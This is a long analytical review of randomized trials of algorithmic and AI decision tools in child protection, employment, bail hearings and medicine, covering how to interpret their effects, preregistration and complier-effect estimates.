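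The first result implies that the investigations were very effective. Random assignment made the two groups equally at risk to begin with. If the children who were not investigated were safer than their counterparts in the comparison group by 0.06 standard deviations, then the investigated children must have been at greater risk than their counterparts, by about 0.14 because there were fewer of them. Yet for harm to fall by 0.05 overall, it must have fallen slightly among the investigated children too. Each investigation would therefore have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than in the comparison group. That is more than a third of the 0.46 difference in harm scores between children whom the county placed in foster care and other children. All these estimates are imprecise, so the true figures could be much smaller and still be consistent with each other, but such a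 large increase in effectiveness is a reason to suspect that the trial overstates the benefit.

Evidence that the teams' attention shifted comes from their written notes. When teams had the score, the share of notes mentioning siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59% (p = 0.059). The share with words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 points from 65% (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills chose the word lists themselves. They also trained a model to predict from a discussion's topics whether the team had seen a score. It did only slightly better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55), so any change in the discussions was small.

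The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell by roughly 0.10 in the cases where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", which were about half of the total, and did not fall in the rest. It also fell more when the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been to hospital. These results fit the idea that the score freed up attention, but Grimon and Mills cannot rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded the team to think about the family's history.

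The original design might have helped tell these apart. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public register of economics experiments, listed extra groups in which teams would see the reasons behind a score, with or without the score itself. The agency later asked for only two groups, one in which teams would see the score and one in which they would not.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

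Grimon and Mills conclude that staff and algorithm together did better than either would have done alone. The trial compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not. The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so they had to simulate that case.

They estimated what would have happened in the comparison group if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where this rule would have led to the same decision the staff made, the records already give the outcome. For children whom the staff investigated but the rule would not have selected, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the rule would have selected, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps.

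With realistic values, staff using the tool still did better than this optimistic simulation of the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simulation gives little support for automating the decision, and it doesn't establish that staff add much to the algorithm either.

A mandatory rule for the very highest scores also seems of limited use. Without the tool, uninvestigated children who scored 20 later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was about 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the difference), so the teams seem to have identified many of these children without a rule.

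### Race and income

In Colorado, the estimated reduction in harm was larger among children whose families received food stamps (0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 among other children), Hispanic children (0.17, compared with 0.03) and Black children (0.27, compared with 0.04). These estimates run counter to critics' fear that a model trained on past decisions will repeat the biases in them. However, none of the differences is statistically significant, and the sample included only 170 Black children.

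In the comparison group, Black children with below-median scores were 43 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with such scores. (Grimon and Mills give 60 points in their text, but 43 in their regression table.) With the tool, this gap almost disappeared, and the change was statistically significant. One explanation is that a low score made it harder to treat a family as high-risk because of its race.

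However, some groups in this comparison had only about 23 children. Among Black children overall, investigations fell by 13 points, which could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis used the exact score instead of splitting children at the median, and the change was not significant in that analysis. They found no sign that the Black children whom teams stopped investigating came to more harm, but with so few children they could have missed an increase.

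The simulation results for the algorithm alone are more discouraging. If the county had investigated the children with the highest risk scores, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the staff did on their own.

### How far to trust the Colorado result

The trial tested many outcomes, so it matters which ones the researchers chose before they saw the data. In September 2022, after the trial had ended but before the hospital records arrived, Grimon and Mills added a detailed list of hospital outcomes to the registry. That list largely fixed the six types of visit in advance, but not the harm index that combines them or the focus on the top 1%. Other ways of combining the visits give similar effects, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

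In August 2025, Grimon and Mills reported improved equity and a 29% fall in injury admissions, but they revised the fall to 21% in the 2026 version of their paper. The larger figure may have come from children who entered the trial in its first year. The effects are bigger in that group, perhaps because children who entered later had only a few months to appear in hospital records. But Grimon and Mills had not preregistered an analysis restricted to first-year entrants, and they now use the full sample. Earlier versions also reported a highly significant joint reduction in disparities, which was caused by a problem with a command in the statistics software. They still write in the 2026 abstract that hospitalizations fell "especially among disadvantaged groups", which is a stronger claim than the estimates support.

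The account of what staff did with the score has changed even more. Halfway through the trial, Grimon and Mills wrote in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* that staff were already sensitive to the risk that the tool measures, and that seeing the score seemed to sharpen their choices. In a later draft, they found that access to the score shifted investigations slightly away from high scorers (p = 0.098). The shift disappeared when they excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to an overflow meeting where staff did not use the tool. In the current version, they find almost no relationship between scores and investigations in either group. The mechanism is therefore much less certain than the fall in hospital visits.

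The randomization also had mistakes. The organization running the tool accidentally overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills dropped. An attempted repair then moved 80 children from the comparison group to the group with scores, and gave siblings with no listed mother separate coin tosses. For example, if any of three such siblings was assigned the tool, all three got it, so their chance of being in the comparison group was 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 2. The analysis adjusts for this. Under the least favourable assumption about the 80 children, the effect on the harm index shrinks to 0.04 and its p-value rises to 0.10.

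The agency's own records show no clear improvement. About 61% of children in the comparison group were reported again. The rate was 1.8 percentage points lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Removals to foster care barely changed. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals, and better decisions might lead to more removals or fewer.

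Two of the reassuring checks are imprecise. The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children assigned a visible score, and their outcomes resembled the comparison group's. This is expected if the score mattered, but the margin of error includes an effect as large as the main one. Grimon and Mills also tested for spillover by checking whether comparison children fared worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no clear evidence of this, but an ordinary day-to-day difference in how many had scores could have changed harm by up to 0.04 in either direction without being clearly detected, nearly as much as the tool's whole effect of 0.05.

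Based on the trial, the score more likely than not prevented some injuries, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The p-value of 0.046 was for an index chosen afterwards, and it is well above the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims.

### Other counties

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a randomized trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado. As Grimon and Mills summarize it, the tool slightly shortened team discussions and somewhat changed investigation rates. Disruption from COVID-19 and the choice of what to randomize left the trial too small to measure what happened to the children.

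The Douglas County trial randomized teams each day, so a family that was reported again was also randomized again. If each report has a 50% chance of getting a score, a family has a 75% chance of having had at least one score after two reports. The comparison group therefore gradually disappears as families are reported again. In the larger Colorado trial, where children averaged 2.2 reports each, Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by fixing each household's assignment at the start.

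The Douglas County researchers also worked on *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), which examines how caseworkers talk about scores. Verbatim transcripts show that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. In the larger trial, by contrast, teams recorded middling scores as often as extreme ones, but they may have recorded scores without using them.

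In Northampton County, staff seem to have followed the score much more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomized 4,752 child referrals over 14 months to test showing investigation supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case file. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. The fall in reports is harder to interpret than a fall in injuries, because removing more children from their homes could reduce reports about their families even if the children were no better off.

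Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, adopted the first such tool in August 2016 without a randomized trial. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses records from 2010 to 2020 to compare the treatment of Black and White children before and after the tool was adopted. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points. It also narrowed the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

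Rittenhouse and colleagues also used a second method to estimate the tool's effect on the racial gap in removals. State law requires the county to investigate certain allegations whatever the score, so they used these reports to estimate how the gap in other reports would have changed without the tool. This assumes that the gap would have followed the same trend in both groups. The two methods gave similar results.

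Allegheny's evidence on race is in one way stronger than Colorado's, because more than half of its reports involve a Black child. But besides showing a score, Allegheny's system recommends an investigation by default for the highest-scoring reports, and the recommendation stands unless a supervisor overrides it. The racial gap narrowed mostly among these reports, so the default may have mattered more than the score, as may also have happened with Kentucky's bail law.

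It is less clear whether Allegheny's decisions became more accurate. Rittenhouse and colleagues found fewer errors of both kinds for Black and White children, but they judged errors by whether the county later removed the child from home. This means early decisions agreed better with later ones, not necessarily that children came to less harm. An earlier evaluation from Allegheny County Analytics (2019) found that a larger share of investigated children needed further action or had another report within 60 days. It also found that accuracy may have fallen slightly for children whom staff did not investigate, and that part of the initial gain faded.

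In a large county in the western United States, a technical limit meant that staff could see risk scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this accidental difference to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. When teams could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk families and chose the less intrusive type of investigation more often. The effects were small and did not extend to high-risk families, and here too they shrank over time. A trial that covers only the first months of a tool's use could easily overstate its later effects.

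A small group of researchers produced many of these studies. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool used in the larger Colorado trial, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes that trial. Grimon and Mills disclose this connection and describe themselves as independent of the developers.

### Job seekers and case queues

Employment offices have tried a different kind of tool, one that recommends a treatment instead of predicting a risk. In a Swiss trial, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner randomly gave half the caseworkers in several pilot offices a system that predicted how each unemployed client would fare in each available job programme. It then suggested the best one. The caseworkers kept full discretion and, as Liu and colleagues report, largely ignored the suggestions, so the trial could not show whether following them would have got more people into work.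 (Even a clear gain for the clients could have come partly at the expense of other job seekers.)

This design addresses a weakness of the child protection tools. A high risk score identifies a child who may come to harm, but not necessarily one whom an investigation would help. Predicting the result of each option comes closer to what a caseworker needs to know. That is also harder, because the records contain only the result of the option chosen.

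An agency can avoid the problem of ignored advice by letting the algorithm make the decision, but the result may be worse. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this in Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which has a similar backlog of cases, although it is not a welfare service. They randomly assigned analysts to receive their case lists from a manager or an algorithm. With the algorithm, the share of cases that analysts finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. The same experiment also randomly gave some cases a suggested completion date, which raised the on-time share by about 4 points.

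## Does AI improve patients' health in randomized trials?

Medicine has more randomized trials of AI than any other field, but most measure what clinicians do, and few measure whether patients get healthier. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, the newest general review, covers 54 randomized trials published between 2017 and 2025 in 17 countries. The smallest had 20 participants and the largest 288,832 clinical interactions. The trials tested 54 different systems, for conditions ranging from heart failure to eating disorders, so the reviewers did not average the results. Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of study. Wang and Baiocchi, for example, counted 149 medical trials in a collection made up mostly of laboratory and vignette studies.

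Among older reviews, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials, 70 of which reported positive results. Most took place at a single centre and measured diagnosis. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarizes another older review, by Lam, which covered 39 trials. Of these, 59% took place at a single centre, and only a third reported how patients responded to treatment. The reviewers judged a fifth of the trials to be at low risk of bias.

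Regulators do not require much evidence that medical AI improves patients' health. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized 1,357 medical devices that use AI. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had tested just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. In heart medicine, where trials are relatively large, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Johnson and Leeson) found 31 randomized trials with almost 1.7 million patients, but still concluded that evidence on hard outcomes was limited.

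### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace one of them in most cases. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomized 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software, Transpara 1.7, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

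The researchers first checked whether the software caused radiologists to miss cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it (p = 0.052). In the full trial the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

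Finding more cancers does not necessarily make women healthier, because some of those cancers would never have caused symptoms. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which come to light before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results:

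| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that were caught at screening. With AI it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but about two-thirds of it came from the extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, interval cancers fell by about 0.7 per 1,000, half the number of extra cancers. The remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never have caused trouble. Finding a cancer one round earlier may save a life, but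 the trial did not measure deaths.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds, such as invasive cancers (75, compared with 89 in the control group). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive, and the numbers are small.

The first two links of the chain held in MASAI. The software identified mammograms that needed a second reader, and the radiologists found more cancers with less reading. On patients' health, the trial shows only that the AI probably did not make interval cancers much more common. The trial also did not test the software without radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared Transpara 1.7 with a newer version on old Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older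 version, but both versions gave that score to about 45% of the interval cancers.

### How a non-inferiority trial works

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, whereas most trials test whether the new method is better. This design suits a tool that saves labour, since a screening programme short of radiologists would benefit from getting the same results with 44% less reading.

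In MASAI, the margin was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers with AI than without it. The researchers could conclude that AI was non-inferior only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates (with AI to without) lay below 1.20. At the comparison group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000, a 20% increase would be 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about one more for every 2,800 women screened.

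The estimate of R was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the margin of 1.20, so the AI narrowly passed. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. By a rough calculation, two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end above the margin.

The confidence interval also includes 1, the value for no difference (p = 0.41). MASAI therefore doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, though a reduction remains the best guess.

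Choosing the margin means judging how many additional missed cancers would be acceptable in return for the saved labour, which statistics cannot settle. A wider margin makes it easier for the new method to pass, and so can a carelessly run trial. If staff ignore the tool, both groups receive much the same care and have similar results. This would hide a benefit in an ordinary trial, but it can let a harmful tool pass a non-inferiority trial. That risk is smaller in MASAI, because the software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

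### Heart tracings and strokes

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, and AI models can detect patterns in it that doctors don't normally see. Yao and colleagues (2021) tested a model that looks for a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. They randomly assigned primary care teams to see the model's results or not, and the teams that saw them made more new diagnoses. This means the model identified some patients correctly and doctors acted on its warnings, since a diagnosis requires a doctor to order a heart ultrasound. But a new diagnosis is a surrogate outcome, because the patient still has to be treated to benefit from it.

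In a Taiwanese trial by Lin and colleagues (2024), doctors received an alert when a hospital patient's ECG suggested a high risk of dying soon. Fewer patients died in the group with alerts, which means the alerts led to care that prevented deaths, and death is an outcome that leaves little room for argument. However, such an alert does not identify what is wrong. It can save lives only if a closer examination reveals something treatable and the hospital has the staff to treat it, so another hospital might not get the same result.

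The AI worked differently in the two ECG trials, through extra diagnoses in one and urgent attention in the other. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* recommends that researchers running future trials state in advance how they expect the AI to help patients, and measure that step directly.

In *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026) randomized 77 hospitals in China with 21,603 stroke patients. Doctors in 38 of the hospitals received a system that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments. Within three months, 2.9% of their patients had another stroke, had a heart attack or died of vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in the other hospitals. The hazard ratio was 0.74 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.93), so these events happened at about three-quarters of the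 comparison group's rate. The benefit was still present after a year.

This is among the best evidence that a decision tool can improve patients' health, but the result is hard to explain. Hospitals with the system delivered 91.4% of the recommended steps in stroke care, compared with 89.8% at the others. With about 7.6 steps per patient, that is roughly 12 more steps per 100 patients. Hospitals with the system also had about one fewer vascular event per 100 patients. If the extra steps were responsible, every 12 of them prevented one event, which is a larger effect than seems plausible for most treatments. The system may have improved care in ways the checklist doesn't cover, such as matching drugs to the cause of the stroke. Staff also knew which hospitals had the system, which could have influenced what they recorded. Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly,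 which is odd if strokes really fell by so much, though there may have been too few deaths to show a difference.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, treat most patients without a doctor. In January 2025 it began using a new version of AI Consult, a tool inside its medical record system. As the clinician fills in the record, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o checks it. The tool shows a green light for no concerns, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can disregard it.

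Penda took part in two randomized studies of the tool. In the first, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, call this a quality improvement study, which makes it sound observational. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded the notes from 5,666 of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI.

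The graders never saw the patients, so they could only find errors that showed up in the notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could lower this error rate even if patients received the same care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 39% of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the graders.

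At first, clinicians did not act on many of the alerts. In the first month, visits in the AI group ended with an unresolved red alert only slightly less often than visits in the comparison group, where the tool ran without showing clinicians its alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions and told each clinician how they ranked. After that, clinicians with the tool left fewer alerts unresolved and its measured effect grew.

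The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care and serious mistakes such as a missed diagnosis. Interviewers who did not know the patient's group phoned on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures.

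Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio, however, favoured the AI, at 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures.

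The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 24 saw clinicians without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics fare worse for other reasons, the raw comparison mixes those differences with the tool's effect. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and it is probably the better guide. But the adjustment turned a slight disadvantage into a sizeable advantage, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. The earlier study avoided much of this problem by randomizing within each clinic.

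Agweyu and colleagues planned for a treatment failure rate of 2% in the comparison group, and the actual rate matched. They nevertheless attribute their imprecise estimate to failures being rarer than expected. Their mistake was in the effect size they assumed, since they designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. If the true reduction were a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%, the trial would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 32,000 patients.

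Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The paper gives a figure of over 100,000 for detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death. His colleague Alastair Denniston said in a statement from the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own. Better decisions would make little difference to these patients.

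The effect may also have been small because some clinicians in the comparison group had already used the tool. The first study ended on 18 April, and the trial began on 22 April in almost the same clinics. If the second randomization ignored the first, about half of the returning clinicians in the comparison group had just spent up to 11 weeks with the tool. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians learned to avoid red alerts before they appeared. If those habits lasted, they would have made the two groups more alike.

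In Kenya, the panel rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought that most of their responses were not justified. There was no clear change in patients' health.

### Better notes or better care?

In the trial, the panel rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as clearly better, with odds ratios of about 1.7. These ratings are again based on the written record. More specific measures of care hardly changed. Clinicians with the tool did not diagnose significantly more high blood pressure or malnutrition, nor did they prescribe antibiotics correctly more often. They spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the language model cost 4 cents. But the researchers decided to analyse costs only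 after the trial, and the 4 cents covers only running the model.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) suggests that judging care from notes can mislead. The study deployed a language model at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. For each patient, a health worker drafted a care plan and could revise it after reading the model's feedback. The study compared these two plans for the same patient, rather than randomizing patients to care with or without AI. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the patients themselves, and assessed the plans in a randomized, blinded comparison.

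The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and liked the advice. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the plans made with AI, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. With AI, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease. In the Nigerian clinics, then, the AI changed what clinicians did but did not clearly improve it. The Kenyan ratings could be misleading in the same way, though differences between the clinics and tools could also explain the contrast.

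### Safety boards, reporting rules and registers

Medical trials have safeguards that trials in policing and welfare usually lack, such as a data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who look at the results while a trial is running. In the Kenyan trial, the board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Researchers had to report every death and other serious event to the board within 48 hours.

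A board can react to obvious harm, but a small trial still provides little information about rare harm. Agweyu and colleagues call the AI assistance safe in their abstract. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the tool cutting the odds of such an event by 70% or nearly doubling them. The researchers concede that the trial was too small to establish safety in this sense. The panel also judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

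Medicine also has a standard for reporting AI trials. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends CONSORT, a checklist of what researchers should report about any randomized trial. The added items include which version of the AI system the researchers tested, how it fitted into clinical work, how people interacted with it and what errors it made. These details matter because a good result applies only to the combination of system, workflow and users that the researchers tested. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that such a result does not show that the model's explanations are correct or that the model would do well alone.

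Agweyu and colleagues followed the CONSORT-AI reporting standard. They named the release of GPT-4o they had used, published its full instructions and reported that a configuration error had given some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool. Without such details, a reader could not tell whether a hospital buying "AI Consult" today would get what the trial tested. Researchers still often omit the version. CONSORT-AI covers only reporting, so a badly designed trial can comply with it fully.

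Registration makes it harder for researchers to change a trial's outcomes after seeing the results. They enter their planned outcomes in a public register, ideally before the first patient joins, and readers can later compare the plan with the paper. Economists also do this, as in Colorado, but it is routine in medicine, and many journals require it. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified 8,532 AI-related studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register. The register also helps readers find trials whose results never appeared. This matters because about four in five published trials in the field are positive.

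### AI that writes the notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They are meant mainly to save doctors time, so researchers mostly measure how much time they save. Microsoft has advertised that its scribe, DAX, saves an average of five minutes per consultation.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares such claims with measurements. The best evidence is a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 238 physicians in 14 specialties. They used DAX, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe, and each group had about 24,000 consultations. Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%), while the 1.7% reduction with DAX was not significant.

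These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the roughly 15% of doctors with access who never used their scribe. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of consultations. If Nabla made no difference to the other consultations, it must have cut the time by nearly 30% where doctors used it. So the drafts probably saved time, but low use limited the average effect. Doctors also reported occasional errors that mattered clinically, and checking for them takes time.

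Two studies without randomization measured time savings in minutes. In one, DAX users' time per patient fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes, but they spent more time on records after hours. In the other, doctors using a scribe called Abridge went from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes per note. A five-minute saving would eliminate nearly all of the original time, but Lobentanzer points out that vendors' figures cover more work than the note itself, so they are not directly comparable with these results.

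Doctors' impressions are a poor measure of whether an AI scribe saves them time. In a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought that a scribe had reduced their documentation time. On average, that time fell by about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for each additional 10 percentage points of use. But the doctors who thought they had saved time were no more likely to have done so than the others.

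## What does a trial measure when people ignore, override or come to depend on the AI?

Doctors in the Los Angeles trial used their AI scribes in only about a third of consultations, and Swiss caseworkers largely ignored the job programmes their system suggested. Trials like these still yield a valid intention-to-treat effect, but that effect depends on both how often people use the tool and how much it helps when they do. Researchers can partly separate the two, but the assumptions they need are more plausible for a pill than for a risk score.

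### The effect among people who use the tool

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital lets doctors open an AI diagnosis tool for a randomly chosen half of their patients. Doctors correctly diagnose 83% of the patients for whom the tool is available and 80% of the others, so the intention-to-treat effect is 3 percentage points. They open the tool for 60% of the patients in the first group.

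Some patients are compliers, which means that the doctor opens the tool if and only if it is assigned. For other patients the doctor would never open it, and for a few the doctor might find a way to use it whatever the assignment. Assignment changes nothing for these last two groups, so the whole effect must come from the compliers:

intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × complier effect

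The share of compliers is the difference in use between the two groups. Therefore

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / difference in use = 3 / 0.60 = 5 points.

If doctors had also opened the tool for 10% of the comparison patients, the difference in use would be 50 points and the complier effect would be 6 points. In the Kenyan trial, doctors did open the tool for some comparison patients.

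Besides random assignment, the calculation requires four conditions. Assignment must affect the outcome only through use of the tool, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. Nobody may do the opposite of what they were assigned, for example by opening the tool only when told not to. Use must differ between the assigned groups, and one patient's assignment must not affect another's diagnosis. Dividing by 0.60 increases the margin of error along with the estimate, from 2 points to 3.3 in this example, so the larger complier effect is not stronger evidence.

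The complier effect of 0.07 in the larger Colorado trial comes from the same division, 0.05 / 0.73, in which a score counts as used only if the team wrote it down. If teams looked at 95% of the scores, the effect per score seen would be about 0.053.

### Seeing a score without following it

Using a pill means swallowing it, but using a decision tool could mean opening it, reading its recommendation or following it, and the definition chosen affects the estimated effect. Suppose that doctors in the hospital example open the tool for 60% of patients but change their diagnosis to match its advice for only 20%. If use means changing the diagnosis, dividing the trial's overall effect by 0.20 gives a complier effect of 15 points.

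That would be right only if the tool did nothing for the other 40% of patients. But a doctor who disagrees with the advice may still order another test because of it. Suppose the tool raises correct diagnoses by 7 points among patients whose doctor follows it and by 4 points among those whose doctor opens it without following it. The average effect over all patients is still 0.20 × 7 + 0.40 × 4 = 3 points, but neither group's effect is 15 points. The exclusion restriction fails because seeing the advice changed care even when the doctor didn't follow it. Colorado may be a real example, since the score may have helped there without leading teams to investigate more of the high scorers.

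Wang and Baiocchi define the groups by agreement with the algorithm instead of by use. A decision is "yielding" if the person would disagree with the recommendation without seeing it but agrees after seeing it. It is "contrarian" if seeing the recommendation turns agreement into disagreement. Their version of the complier effect divides the change in outcomes by the change in agreement. It assumes that no decisions are contrarian, which a trial cannot check directly because nobody sees the same decision made both with and without the recommendation. It also assumes that the tool affects the person the decision is about only by changing the decision.

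### Bail hearings in Dane County

The Dane County trial shows how much an average can conceal. The county's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives separate scores for the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses the defendant's criminal history and age but not race or sex. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation for cash bail or for a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a written promise to return. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. With or without the PSA, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from the lawyers.

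Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, counting only each defendant's first hearing. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the score. However, the counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reveal two changes in opposite directions:

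| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 75% when the judge had, a difference of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). The score therefore had some influence, but it barely shows in the average rate of cash bail.

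A complier effect calculated from these data would be nearly useless. By Imai and colleagues' counts, 28.0% of defendants in the comparison group and 27.3% in the group with scores committed a new crime. Dividing the difference of 0.7 points by 0.056 gives a reduction of 12 points among yielding decisions, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 84 points to an increase of about 60. The estimate also averages two opposite changes, since some yielding decisions moved a defendant to cash bail and others to release.

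### Safe, preventable and risky defendants

Imai and colleagues wanted to know whether the score led the judge to set bail for the right people. They divided defendants by what each would do under either decision, here simplified to release or detention:

| Group | If released | If detained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Risky | New crime | New crime |

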